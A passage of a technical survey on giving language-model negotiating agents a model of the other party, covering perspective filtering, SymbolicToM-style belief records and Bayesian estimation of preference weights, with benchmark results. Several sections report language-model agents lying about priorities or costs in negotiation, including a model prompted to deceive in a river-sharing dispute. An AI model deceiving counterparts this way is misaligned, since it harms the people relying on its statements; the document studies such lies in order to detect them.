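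With GPT-4, this raised accuracy on ToMi's questions about what one character thinks another believes from 75.75% under SimToM to 94.5%. But when Lei and colleagues ran both methods on Hi-ToM with four newer models, TimeToM beat SimToM by half a point with GPT-5.4 and trailed it by 3.5 to 13.5 points with the other three.

Time stamps also help with questions about the past. If Asha's agent needs to infer what Ben's agent believed before a certain message, the scaffold can end the transcript just before that message. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) treats recovering an earlier belief as a separate problem from inferring the current one, because new information can interfere with recalling the old.

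RecToM, a method by Lei and colleagues, filters information by who had access to it. A private message, for example, is visible only to its sender and recipient. For nested questions, the method filters repeatedly. To find out what Ben's agent thinks Asha's agent believes, it first builds the view of Ben's agent, then removes whatever Asha's agent could not have observed. The full method also keeps a running record of facts, and with it GPT-5.4 answered every Hi-ToM question correctly. Without the record, repeated filtering still scored between 2.75 and 4.5 points higher than SimToM on Hi-ToM, depending on the model.

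### Filtering in the sale of the machine

A negotiating agent can filter more reliably than a model reading a story, because the software that delivers the messages already records who received each one. Ordinary code can select the shared messages, so the model doesn't have to judge who knows what.

To predict what Ben's agent will do next, the code copies the shared conversation and the list of issues into a fresh prompt. It leaves out Asha's weights, her reservation value, her instructions and everything she and her agent have said in the private channel. It also leaves out any notes the agent has written for itself, because those may mix private and shared information. The prompt asks the model, in the position of Ben's agent, what it expects and what it will do. The main agent then receives the prediction and chooses an offer with Asha's sheet in view, since it can't judge an offer without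 her weights.

Suppose the machine could ship tomorrow, but Ben's agent has been told only about the usual six-week delivery. With Asha's private facts in the prompt, the model may predict that Ben's agent will ask for delivery this week, and Asha's agent may wait for a request that never comes. Without those facts, the model is more likely to predict that Ben's agent will assume delivery takes six weeks, which gives Asha's agent a reason to raise early delivery itself.

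For some questions, removing every private fact would discard useful evidence. Suppose Asha has heard that Ben's old machine broke down last week and told her agent. This is good evidence that Ben wants early delivery, so the agent should keep the fact when estimating what he wants. But Ben may not realise that Asha has heard, so the agent should remove it when predicting what Ben's agent thinks Asha knows. The builder therefore has to label each private fact with who knows it, as well as the channel it came through.

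### What filtering cannot supply

In ToMi and BigToM, the text contains everything the character knows, so the filter only has to delete what the character doesn't know. In the sale, deleting Asha's secrets leaves only what the two agents share, which doesn't include Ben's weights.

Wilf and colleagues saw how a model handles such gaps when they tried SimToM on 30 hand-picked questions from CosmosQA, a dataset of everyday situations. They examined the outputs without scoring them. One question came from a blog post whose writer wondered why a romantic interest had not answered a message. When GPT-3.5 described that person's perspective, it suggested they might have been busy with schoolwork. The post mentioned studying only in passing, but the guess was right. In other cases the model guessed wrong, and once it wrote a detailed perspective around a premise it had made up.

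*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) raises a related objection, that filtering applies only when something in the world changes and a character could have missed it. It instead begins the model's answer with a fixed phrase about putting ourselves in the character's shoes. This works with any kind of question, but it leaves the whole context in place, including any private pay-off sheet.

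In the sale, the effect of filtering depends on what the model assumes about Ben once Asha's weights are removed. When it projected her weights onto him, it estimated that the package of full price, early delivery and a middling warranty was worth 0.25 to him instead of 0.65. If it instead treats the three issues as equally important to Ben, it values the package at 0.5, the same as the even split, and no longer has a reason to rule it out. But the model may fall back on the stereotype that buyers care most about price. If it guesses weights of 0.6 for price, 0.3 for warranty and 0.1 for delivery, its estimate is 0.25 again.

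No published test appears to have measured whether hiding an agent's own pay-offs makes its estimates of the other side more accurate. In the projection test of Li and colleagues, the outside reader always had a pay-off sheet of some kind. A reader with no sheet would receive the same prompt in the mirror and inverse conditions, so the gap between them would disappear apart from random variation. The reader would not necessarily be more accurate, because it could be equally wrong in both. To test accuracy, the builder needs to add a condition without a sheet and check whether the reader names the right top priority more often than it does with an ordinary sheet. Some projection could also remain, because Asha's offers are still in the shared conversation and reveal what she cares about.

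It is still reasonable to hide the sheet when the agent estimates Ben's preferences, but the expected gain in accuracy is an untested inference.

### Signs of a bad filter

A builder can detect most filtering errors by reading the filtered text and running a few extra trials. The main signs are these:

- The prediction changes when a private fact changes. The builder can raise Asha's reservation value, leave the shared messages as they were and run the prediction again. Any difference beyond normal random variation means that private information is getting through.
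- The model does worse when the other party is correctly informed. On ToMi, GPT-4's accuracy on questions about true beliefs fell from 90.75% with a direct question to 81.75% with SimToM, which could happen if the filter deleted events the character had seen. A test made up only of false-belief questions would miss this.
- The model credits a latecomer with the whole conversation. Lei and colleagues found this error on FanToM when someone had heard only the end of a discussion, and when later remarks were related to earlier ones.
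- Everyone seems to know the same things. *UniToMBench* reports that models sometimes answered this way even with SimToM.
- The filtered text contains a fact that the original does not. Code can copy messages word for word, which prevents this, but a model asked to summarise what someone knows may add to it.
- The model is sure of the other side's priorities before the other side has written anything. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) includes a prompt that asks agents about the others' preferences before the first round. If the answer hardly changes after several offers, it probably reflects the model's assumptions and not the conversation.

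If the predictions are poor and the cause is unclear, the builder can filter a few dozen transcripts by hand and rerun the second request. A large improvement means the automatic filter was the problem. If accuracy stays low, either the model is reasoning badly from the right information or the shared conversation does not contain the answer.

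## Keeping an explicit record of what each party knows and wants

Filtering rebuilds the other party's view from the transcript every time the agent needs a prediction. A belief record stores that view and updates it after each message, so the agent can look up what the other party knows. The record can also include what the other party has shown it wants, which filtering can't supply.

### How SymbolicToM builds its graphs

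Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced SymbolicToM, the best-known belief record for language models, in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. It stores beliefs as graphs whose nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms. Each link is a relation such as "is in", stored with the story sentence it came from. One graph records the true state of the story. The others record what each character believes and what each character thinks another believes.

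In the paper's example, Alice leaves some celery in a basket and goes out of the room. Bob, who has stayed behind, then moves it to a box. SymbolicToM processes that last sentence as follows:

1. A classifier compares the sentence with every link in the true graph and flags the ones it contradicts, here "the celery is in the basket".
2. A language model restates the action as its result, "the celery is in the box", and a separate tool turns this into a new link.
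3. The method looks for witnesses, who are all the characters connected to the new link by any chain of links. Bob is in the room and counts as one, but Alice has left.
4. It deletes the contradicted link. It does this last because an earlier deletion could cut a witness off from the event.
5. It makes the same changes in the graphs that involve only witnesses. Bob's graph now has the celery in the box. Alice's graph still has it in the basket, and so does the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes.

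A character can also learn things that the story doesn't state. A character who enters a room sees who and what is in it, so the method copies that part of the true graph into the character's graph and removes whatever is out of date.

To answer "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?", SymbolicToM picks out the names in order, retrieves the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes, and shortens the question to "Where is the celery?" The language model receives the story sentences attached to the graph's links, in their original order and wording, rather than the graph itself. It answers as if those sentences were the whole story. SymbolicToM is therefore also a perspective filter, with the graph determining which sentences to keep.

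The method stores one graph for every ordered list of names up to the chosen depth. With *n* characters and depth *m*, there are *n*<sup>*m*</sup> graphs, so memory use grows exponentially with depth. Two characters require four graphs at depth two and eight at depth three, while five characters require 25 and 125. Sclar and colleagues used depth two throughout, and they suggest building only the graphs needed to answer the questions if memory runs short.

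### Results on stories

Sclar and colleagues tested SymbolicToM on ToMi, after correcting some wrong labels and adding sentences that say which room each container is in. They also wrote longer stories with the same kinds of events and asked third-order questions about some of them, such as where A thinks B thinks A will search. Each cell gives the model's accuracy without SymbolicToM, then with it.

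| Model | ToMi | Two rooms | Three characters | Four containers | Third-order questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 54% → 92% | 20% → 92% | 25% → 91% | 39% → 90% | 19% → 90% |
| GPT-4 | 76% → 96% | 58% → 100% | 62% → 100% | 97% → 100% | 26% → 100% |
| GPT-3 Curie, trained on ToMi | 98.5% | 51% | 68% | 32% | 76% |

The trained model did best on ToMi but fell to between 32% and 76% on the altered stories, so it had learned ToMi's patterns more than a general skill. SymbolicToM needed no training and kept its gains on those stories.

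On questions about where an object really was, the method lowered GPT-3 Davinci's accuracy from 86% to 77%. Flan-T5-XXL, a smaller open model, fell from 63% to 13% because it tended to name the room instead of the container. When sentences were paraphrased to say that characters "stowed" or "hid" an object instead of "moved" it, the method more often stored a wrong fact or failed to delete an old one, but it still improved the models' answers about beliefs.

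These results are now out of date. Sclar and colleagues argued that larger models would not acquire theory of mind through scale alone, because they considered it inherently symbolic. Newer models answer simple false-belief questions almost perfectly without graphs, and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that models handle nested beliefs with the same mechanism they use for simple ones. Saxena and colleagues tested a prompt modelled on SymbolicToM with Llama-3.1-8B and found only modest gains, from 41.4% to 47.5% on Hi-ToM and from 42.5% to 48.8% on OpenToM. The same model scored higher (60.3% and 56.4%) when they gave it example questions with answers from the same group of stories.

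Keeping records still helps newer models on harder material, particularly when ordinary code updates the records. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model translated each story into a starting state and a list of actions, such as opening a container or telling someone something. A program then carried out each action only if its conditions held, and recorded who had seen each object and heard each remark. The model answered from this record. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on MMToM-QA (one person's actions in a house), MuMa-ToM (several people acting and talking) and FanToM.

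| Version | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own rules for updating | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Fixed rules, but no program to apply them | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Fixed rules that a program applies | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

The program added between 5 and 11 points without any extra calls to the model. The full method also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on MMToM-QA from 69.4% with step-by-step reasoning to 90.9%. Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can keep track of events. Their results are therefore good evidence for recording what people know, but weaker evidence for recording what people want.

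### What the graphs leave out

SymbolicToM's graphs hold beliefs about the state of the world and leave out opinions and preferences. ToMi includes sentences about whether a character loves or hates an object, but only as distractors that don't affect the answer. In a negotiation, such sentences would be among the most useful. Asha's agent could record in a belief graph that Ben's agent expects delivery to take six weeks, but not how much Ben would give to have the machine sooner.

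Some later graphs do include desires. *EvolvTrip* (2025) reads novels and stores what each character believes, wants, feels and intends, with links to earlier parts of the plot. Yi and colleagues also found that an accurate record of events can help a model infer a goal. On MMToM-QA's questions about what a person was trying to find, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. But those goals are household objects, and the person's movements are clearly visible. A counterpart's offers are usually ambiguous, and *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that inferring goals from ambiguous actions is one of the areas where scaffolds still make most of their errors.

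SymbolicToM's treatment of speech also needs to change. It is designed to store a spoken claim in the graphs of those who heard it, though the stories in ToMi never tested this. In a sale, almost everything that happens is speech, and a party may not believe what it hears. If Asha's agent mentions a rival buyer, the record should show that Ben's agent was told about one, not that it believes there is one.

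### A preference record for the sale

A builder can adapt SymbolicToM by replacing its links between objects with entries about what the other side wants. Sclar and colleagues did not propose or test this adaptation. Each entry has five parts:

- the issue, such as price or delivery
- the stance, meaning what the other side wants on that issue or how much it matters
- the source utterance, copied word for word
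- the turn in which it appeared
- the status, which is "stated" if the other side said it, "inferred" if the agent worked it out from an offer or a refusal, and "contradicted" if later evidence overturned it.

Suppose Ben's agent first writes that price matters most and that Ben would also like a longer warranty. Asha's agent offers a discount in return for delivery in six weeks. In its second message, Ben's agent refuses because six weeks is too late. In its third, it takes back what it said about price. The record then looks like this, where each turn is one message from Ben's agent.

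| Turn | Issue | Stance | Source utterance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price | Matters most | "Price matters most to us." | Contradicted in turn 3 |
| 1 | Warranty | Wants it longer | "We'd also like a longer warranty." | Stated |
| 2 | Delivery, price | Prefers earlier delivery to the discount | "Six weeks is too late, even with the discount." | Inferred |
| 3 | Price | Will pay more if delivery is early | "I overstated price. We can pay more if you ship this month." | Stated |

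A buyer who cares most about price might still turn down a small discount that meant a long wait, so the refusal in turn 2 does not by itself contradict the claim about price. The claim keeps the status "stated" until Ben's agent withdraws it in turn 3.

If the record left out the retraction, Asha's agent might offer Ben a low price in exchange for late delivery, which would leave both worse off than the even split. With the retraction recorded, the agent has good reason to offer early delivery at full price, which is better for both. The record still doesn't show where warranty ranks, because Ben's agent has never had to choose between warranty and anything else. To find out, Asha's agent can ask or make an offer that forces the choice.

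SymbolicToM deletes a contradicted fact, but a preference record should keep it and change its status. The old entry shows that Ben's agent has misstated a priority once, which helps Asha's agent decide how far to trust its next claim. The record should also include the reason for the change. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* labels each change of belief in its test dialogues with the old belief, the new one and a type, such as a correction or new information. If Ben's agent is correcting itself, price was never the top priority, but if Ben's old machine broke down yesterday, the first statement may have been true when the agent made it.

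The record also needs to list each fact and who has received it. The fact that the machine could ship tomorrow is first marked as known only to Asha's side. When Asha's agent mentions it in the shared conversation, code can add Ben's agent to the parties who have received it, just as SymbolicToM updates the graphs of witnesses.

### Negotiating agents that keep such records

The closest published design is in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses. Before each message, a separate prompt updates a private summary of the negotiation. The summary lists each side's offers, the best package the other side has proposed so far, and the other side's limits. It also rates each issue as high, medium or low priority for the other side and tags the rating as stated or a hypothesis. An issue is high priority if the other side says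 so or repeatedly resists conceding on it, and low priority if the other side gives it up easily. The prompt tells the model to keep important facts until something contradicts them, remove entries that newer ones replace, and mark missing information as "not yet" instead of guessing.

Zhu and colleagues tested this record in a job negotiation over several issues, with the same model playing both sides. They measured the joint surplus, the two sides' total gain over walking away. The record alone raised it significantly for three of 12 models (Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). When they added a second prompt for planning the next move, six models improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among them, so the planning step may have cancelled out its gain from the record.

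The strongest models had little room to improve. With the record and planning together, GPT-5 rose from 96.0% of the highest possible surplus to 97.0%, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80.0% to 90.3%. Business students reached 87.4%. Zhu and colleagues ran 20 negotiations per model, which is too few to detect a small effect reliably. They also measured the deals but not the ratings, so the gains could have come from a clearer list of offers rather than a better understanding of the other side's priorities.

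Adding the record and planning also seems to make some models worse at arithmetic. In exercises with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct calculations fell from 80.0% to 56.8% when they were added. Grok 3 Mini's fell from 80.6% to 62.5%, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 100%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the longer context overloads weaker models. A builder can reduce this risk by having code calculate what each deal is worth.

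### Who writes the record

Builders can let the negotiating agent keep its own notes. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of whether negotiating agents protect private information, an agent can save a strategic observation instead of sending a message. This is easy to build, but nothing ensures that the agent records a retraction. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) instead uses a dedicated prompt after every move in a dialogue to have a model identify which beliefs, goals and commitments to add or remove for each of the two speakers.

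Code can keep some records without calling a model. The trading agents in *TradeWar* (2026) keep a short profile of each counterpart's trustworthiness, predictability and tendency to concede. Fixed rules update the profile based on what the counterpart signs, how its demands change, and whether it delivers. A counterpart that delivers less than it promised gets a lower reliability score, even if its messages are friendly.

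For the sale, it makes sense to split the work between code and a model. Offers and acceptances have a fixed form, so code can record them exactly. A model has to read the free text and propose entries, and code can then check that each entry names a real issue and that its source utterance appears in the transcript. Yi and colleagues' results support this split, but they come only from stories. They also suggest that the builder should fix the list of fields in advance, since GPT-4o did worst when it had to write its own rules.

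Zhu and colleagues told their model to summarise the transcript without copying sentences from it. This keeps the record short but makes errors harder to find. Keeping the exact words also helps with estimating Ben's weights by Bayesian updating, because a module can recheck the wording if the agent's reading later seems doubtful.

### When entries expire

*MAGPIE* shows each agent only its five most recent notes. With this limit, an agent that noted Ben's request for a longer warranty would no longer see it after five more notes, even if Ben still wanted it. Preferences should stay in the record until something contradicts them, which is the rule Zhu and colleagues use.

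The record should store each rejected offer as a whole package, not just its price. In the sale, Ben might reject a high price with late delivery but accept the same price with early delivery. The scheduling agents in *MASBench* (2026) share a list of rejected meeting times and avoid proposing them again, which works because a person who is busy on Tuesday at ten usually stays busy. Entries tied to a date, such as an offer open until Friday, should expire on that date.

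### How deep to nest

A negotiating agent rarely needs more than two levels. For Asha's agent, the first holds what Ben wants and knows, and the second holds what Ben's agent has heard about Asha. The second is useful because it shows which of her priorities she has already revealed. Sclar and colleagues used graphs of depth two even for the third-order questions in their test, and GPT-4 answered all of those questions correctly. They suggest that two levels were enough to hide the parts of the story the characters couldn't know about.

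Deeper levels are also less reliable when the other side may be bluffing. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found that scaffolds still failed on nested beliefs under deception. An entry about what Ben's agent thinks Asha's agent believes about Ben would rest on several uncertain guesses, and one wrong guess would undermine the rest.

### How records fail

The most serious failure is an extraction error that persists. An agent that misreads a message in the transcript may read it correctly on the next turn, but once the misreading is in the record, the agent treats it as a fact on every later turn. Yi and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers and traced 13 to a wrong or incomplete record. In one story, the model had classified a kitchen cabinet as a location instead of an object, so the program did not let the character open it and stopped updating without reporting an error. The final record showed that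 the character had looked in no cabinets.

A model can also misinterpret the conversation it is recording. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* describes models that treat claims, questions and jokes as literal facts. If Ben's agent asks whether early delivery is possible, the model may record early delivery as a demand. Checking that the quotation appears in the transcript would not catch this, because the agent did say those words and the model misinterpreted them. The builder has to compare a sample of entries with the transcript by hand.

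Good decisions don't prove that the record is right. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), a small model chose the right source of information 158 times, but its separate table of beliefs contained at least one error in 157 of those cases. The choice often depended on only one entry in the table. Asha's agent could likewise make the right offer on delivery while its entry on warranty was wrong, and the mistake wouldn't show until the talks turned to warranty.

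Stale entries are easier to detect. The builder can add a retraction to a saved transcript, update the record, and check that the old entry changes status. Indirect retractions, such as "price is less of a concern now", are also worth testing, because the paraphrasing results suggest that models handle them less well than plain ones.

Finally, the agent may ignore a correct record. Cosentino and colleagues in effect gave agents a perfect record by putting a ranked list of the other side's priorities in the prompt. When both sides had such a list, the sum of their values rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal outcome is worth 1. When only the seller had one, the seller did worse than with no list, and the buyer did better. Models also make many errors in story tests when given correct tables of beliefs.

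A builder can test whether an agent uses its record by changing one entry. For example, the builder can swap Ben's priorities so that price comes first and delivery last, then ask Asha's agent for its next offer several times with each version of the record. Both prompts should leave out the transcript, which would contradict the altered entry, and should otherwise be the same. If the offers don't change, the agent is not acting on the record, and making the record more accurate will not improve its deals.

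## Estimating preference weights from offers and statements

Asha's agent may know from a preference record that Ben wants early delivery, but not how much he would pay for it. An opponent-modelling module estimates this from his agent's offers and statements by revising the probabilities of hypotheses about his preference weights. The method works only if the builder can list the issues in advance, as they can for the sale of the machine.

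### Learning from offers

Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, designed a program that learns the other side's preferences within a single negotiation. It may see only 5 to 30 moves, so they limited the preferences it could consider by making four assumptions:

- The value of a deal is a weighted sum over its issues.
- The weights follow from a ranking of the issues. With three issues, the top one has a weight of 0.50, the next 0.33 and the last 0.17.
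- On each issue, a party's satisfaction rises steadily across the range, falls steadily, or peaks at one point.
- A party first asks for the deal it likes best and then gradually concedes.

The assumption about concessions is what lets the program learn weights. It sets a target utility for each round, meaning how much an offer should be worth to the party making it. Hindriks and Tykhonov used a target of 1 − 0.05*t* in round *t*, which falls to 0.9 by round 2. The program works out what the offer would be worth to the other side under each hypothesis and compares this with the target:

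Likelihood of the offer = exp(−(*U* − *T*)² / 2*σ*²)

Here *U* is the offer's value under the hypothesis, *T* is the target, and *σ* sets how far an offer can be from the target before it counts heavily against the hypothesis. With a small *σ*, the probabilities shift quickly, but a wrong hypothesis can end up with a high probability if the other side concedes in some other way. To apply Bayes' rule, the program multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

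An opening demand for the best outcome on every issue has the same likelihood under all the weights, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged.

Agents with this module reached better deals. In a four-issue negotiation against a fixed opponent, the learning agent got 0.83 and left the opponent 0.76. An agent that assumed the opponent cared equally about every issue got 0.78 and left 0.77, and an agent that considered only its own preferences got 0.64 and left 0.56. In a five-issue job negotiation, only the learning agents came close to a Pareto-efficient deal. Hindriks and Tykhonov left the accuracy of the learned preferences to future work, so these results don't measure how well the module inferred the weights.

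### Adding what the other side says

Language-model agents may make even fewer offers. The supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) lasted 2.98 rounds on average. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, by Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, extends the 2008 method by also using the other side's statements.

Earlier programs estimated priorities by counting offers and stated preferences. *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* explains that this doesn't work directly on free text, so researchers first had to annotate each utterance. Konishi and colleagues have a language model annotate the utterances by turning each statement into a signal with a target and a stance. The target is an issue, an option within an issue, or a comparison between two issues or two options, and the stance is "prefer" or "oppose".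 The language model doesn't estimate any weights in this step.

A formula known as Luce's choice rule converts the signal into a likelihood. The rule holds that people choose an option with a probability proportional to its value. Here it gives the chance that a party expresses a preference for an issue:

Likelihood of "prefers this issue" = the issue's weight / the sum of all the weights

If delivery has 0.6 of Ben's total weight, then under the rule 60% of his stated preferences should concern delivery and 40% something else. A single remark favouring the warranty therefore doesn't rule out that delivery matters most to him.

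The module then combines everything by multiplication:

New probability ∝ old probability × likelihood of the offer × likelihood of the statement

This product treats the offer and the statement as separate pieces of evidence. However, Konishi and colleagues also prompt the parser to infer unstated preferences, partly from a party's proposals, and to return at least one signal for every party. The module can then count the same offer twice or treat a guess as a statement. For the sale, it would be safer to give the parser only the text of the messages and let it return no signals for a party that has stated no preference.

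### The update in the sale of the machine

Suppose Asha's agent considers three hypotheses about Ben: price-first, delivery-first and warranty-first. Under each hypothesis, Ben gives a weight of 0.6 to the named issue and 0.2 to each of the other two. The agent starts by assigning each hypothesis a probability of one third.

Ben's agent offers to pay full price in return for early delivery and a long warranty. This is worth 0.4 to Ben if price comes first (0.2 for delivery and 0.2 for the warranty) and 0.8 if delivery or warranty comes first. With a target of 0.9 and a *σ* of 0.2, the likelihoods are:

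Price-first: exp(−(0.4 − 0.9)² / 0.08) = 0.04

Delivery-first or warranty-first: exp(−(0.8 − 0.9)² / 0.08) = 0.88

Ben's agent then writes that delivery matters most. Luce's rule gives this statement a likelihood of 0.6 under the delivery-first hypothesis and 0.2 under each of the others.

| Hypothesis | Start | After the offer | After the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-first | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
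| Delivery-first | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Warranty-first | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The offer almost rules out price as the top priority, because a buyer who cared most about price would be unlikely to concede fully on it so early. The offer doesn't show whether delivery or warranty matters more, since Ben's agent asked for both, but the statement favours delivery.

The module estimates each weight by averaging its values across the hypotheses according to their probabilities. For delivery this gives 0.74 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.30 for warranty and 0.20 for price. These are Ben's true weights, although none of the three hypotheses contained them. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but a mixture of simple hypotheses can often represent preferences that no single hypothesis describes. Hindriks and Tykhonov used such mixtures to approximate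 more complicated preferences within an issue.

### How a bluff misleads the update

Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly truthful. If Ben's agent had instead written that the warranty matters most, the probabilities would be 0.01 for price-first, 0.25 for delivery-first and 0.74 for warranty-first, and the estimated weights for delivery and warranty would swap. The package of full price, early delivery and a middling warranty, which is worth 0.65 to Ben, would appear to be worth only 0.55. Asha's agent might then offer a longer warranty, even though Ben would have agreed without it.

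Offers help the module resist a bluff only when they contradict it, so a bluff about price would have misled it much less. If Ben's agent says that price matters most just after offering to pay the full price, price-first rises only from 0.02 to 0.07.

Repeating a bluff makes it more effective because the module treats every statement as new evidence. If Ben's agent says twice that the warranty matters most, the probability of warranty-first rises to 0.90. To prevent this, the scaffold can check each claim against the preference record and pass it to the module only once.

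A negotiator's most profitable lie may be to claim the same priorities as the other side. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) looked for the false priorities that would gain a negotiator the most while the deal still seemed fair to the other party. Claiming the other side's priorities works best when both sides rank the issues and can divide each one in the same way. Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie because it makes one side's gain look like the other's loss.

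In the sale, Ben's agent could claim that Ben has the same weights as Asha: 0.6 for price, 0.3 for warranty and 0.1 for delivery. It could then ask for early delivery, a long warranty and a sixth of the price range. This package is worth 0.5 to Asha and, under the false weights, 0.5 to Ben, so it looks like an even split, but its true value to Ben is 0.83. Asha could have had 0.75 from the package in which Ben gets 0.65.

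Gratch and colleagues had 75 people read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit and decide whether to accept an offer. When the other party falsely claimed to share the participant's priorities, 88% accepted. When it described its priorities honestly, 58% accepted the same offer, which then looked unfair.

Language models can mislead a counterpart in the same way. In an example from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), two countries negotiate over a shared river. Country A cares most about irrigation and is prompted to deceive. It leads Country B to believe that hydropower, B's top priority, is also central to A, and gets the better deal.

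A mismatch between words and offers can reveal the lie. Ben's agent has to claim that price matters most while asking mainly for delivery and warranty, and the module would detect the inconsistency. Gratch and colleagues also suggest countering with a different deal that would be worth the same to the other side if its claims were true. Asha's agent could offer five-sixths of the price range with late delivery and a short warranty. That is also worth 0.5 under the weights Ben's agent has claimed, so an honest counterpart would have no reason to object. Its true value to Ben is only 0.17, so a bluffing agent would probably resist.

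### Giving statements less weight

Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability parameter that depends on how well a party's statements match its offers, but they did not test one. A simple version mixes the likelihood from Luce's rule with a uniform likelihood, which treats the statement as a random choice of issue:

Discounted likelihood = *r* × Luce likelihood + (1 − *r*) / *n*

Here *r* is the reliability, between 0 and 1, and *n* is the number of issues. With three issues and an *r* of 0.5, a likelihood of 0.6 becomes 0.47 and a likelihood of 0.2 becomes 0.27. The table shows the probabilities after the offer and the statement, with the statement given full weight and half weight.

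| Hypothesis | True statement, full | True statement, half | Warranty bluff, full | Warranty bluff, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-first | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Delivery-first | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Warranty-first | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Giving statements half weight makes the bluff less harmful, but it makes the true statement less useful by the same amount. The module also still ranks the wrong issue higher until it gets better evidence, such as a later offer that gives up some warranty to keep early delivery. The agent could also ask a question that separates the two issues.

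The right value of *r* depends on the counterpart and the negotiation. Zhu and colleagues found that o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% when it negotiated several issues and 46.8% when it negotiated only a price. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 23.3% and 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues think price bargaining encourages lying because most arguments about a price rest on claims that nobody can check, such as costs or rival quotes. Many of these lies have nothing to do with priorities, so a builder shouldn't turn the rates directly into values of *r*. A better method is to run trial negotiations and compare each stated priority with the party's private sheet.

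Even a well-chosen *r* is limited because a liar doesn't choose an issue at random. If Ben's agent names the issue that matters most to Asha, it may be telling the fixed-pie lie, so the builder might set a lower *r* for such claims. But this would also discount the claims of honest counterparts who share Asha's priorities.

Sincere language can also cause problems. Zhang and colleagues compared simulated counterparts whose messages reliably hinted at their stance with counterparts whose messages revealed little. All 13 models captured less of the surplus when the counterparts gave hints, though the difference could be due to chance for four of them. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the agents to concede too much. A parser that keeps only the target and the stance removes the tone from the estimate, but the main agent may still react to the tone when it reads the message.

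### When the assumed concessions are wrong

The module's estimate depends heavily on the target. If the builder expects Ben's agent to concede quickly and sets the target at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same offer gives price-first a probability of 0.58 and each of the others 0.21. The agent's offer to pay the full price would then be taken as evidence that Ben probably cares most about price, because an offer worth 0.4 to Ben is closer to the target than one worth 0.8.

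The value of *σ* also matters. If the target stays at 0.9 but *σ* rises from 0.2 to 1.0, the offer leaves price-first at 0.31 and the others at 0.35, so the module learns almost nothing. Konishi and colleagues report a *σ* of 1.0 but not the scale of their utilities, so other builders can't simply copy it. On a scale from 0 to 1, offers would have almost no effect with that setting, and on a scale from 0 to 100 it would be extremely strict.

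Language-model agents may not concede steadily. According to *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini rarely adapted to the scenario but sometimes made large, badly placed concessions when it had both dialogue and context. GPT-4o-mini conceded more when there was dialogue. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening offers influenced final agreements far more than the parties' weights did. If a counterpart's offers hardly reflect its weights, the module can't recover the weights from them.

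A builder can estimate the concession pattern from trial negotiations, where the private sheets show what each offer was worth to the party making it. The average value in each round gives the target, and the spread around that average gives *σ*. It also helps to rerun the update with a few other targets. If the leading hypothesis changes, the estimate depends more on the assumed target than on the offers.

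Hindriks and Tykhonov point out that if the probabilities stay nearly even after several offers, the module isn't learning, perhaps because the other side is bidding erratically. But because the module rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, one hypothesis can look convincing even when all of them fit badly. The builder can catch this by logging the sum of the products before rescaling. If the sum is much lower than in the trials, the true preferences may be missing from the list.

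### The sports park experiment

Konishi and colleagues tested their method in a scenario from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, in which six parties negotiate five issues about a proposed sports park. Of the 720 possible deals, only three are acceptable to all six parties, and 21 are acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto. GPT-4.1 played every party in 500 negotiations per method, each lasting up to 24 rounds.

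The experiments compared the full method with agents that had no module, agents whose module used only offers, and agents for which GPT-4.1 directly guessed how many points each option was worth to the other parties. In some runs only the leading party estimated preferences, and in others all six did. The table shows the share of runs that ended with all six in agreement and the average squared error of the leading party's estimates.

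| Method | Agreement, one party uses it | Agreement, all use it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 0.37 | 0.37 | None |
| Offers only | 0.45 | 0.56 | 189 |
| Offers and statements | 0.46 | 0.62 | 159 |
| Direct guesses | 0.40 | 0.32 | 163 |

The module helped most when everyone used it. In that case, adding statements to offers raised full agreement from 0.56 to 0.62, a gain of just under twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Agreement among at least five parties, including both with a veto, fell slightly, from 0.92 with offers only to 0.89 with statements added. Without a module, it was 0.76.

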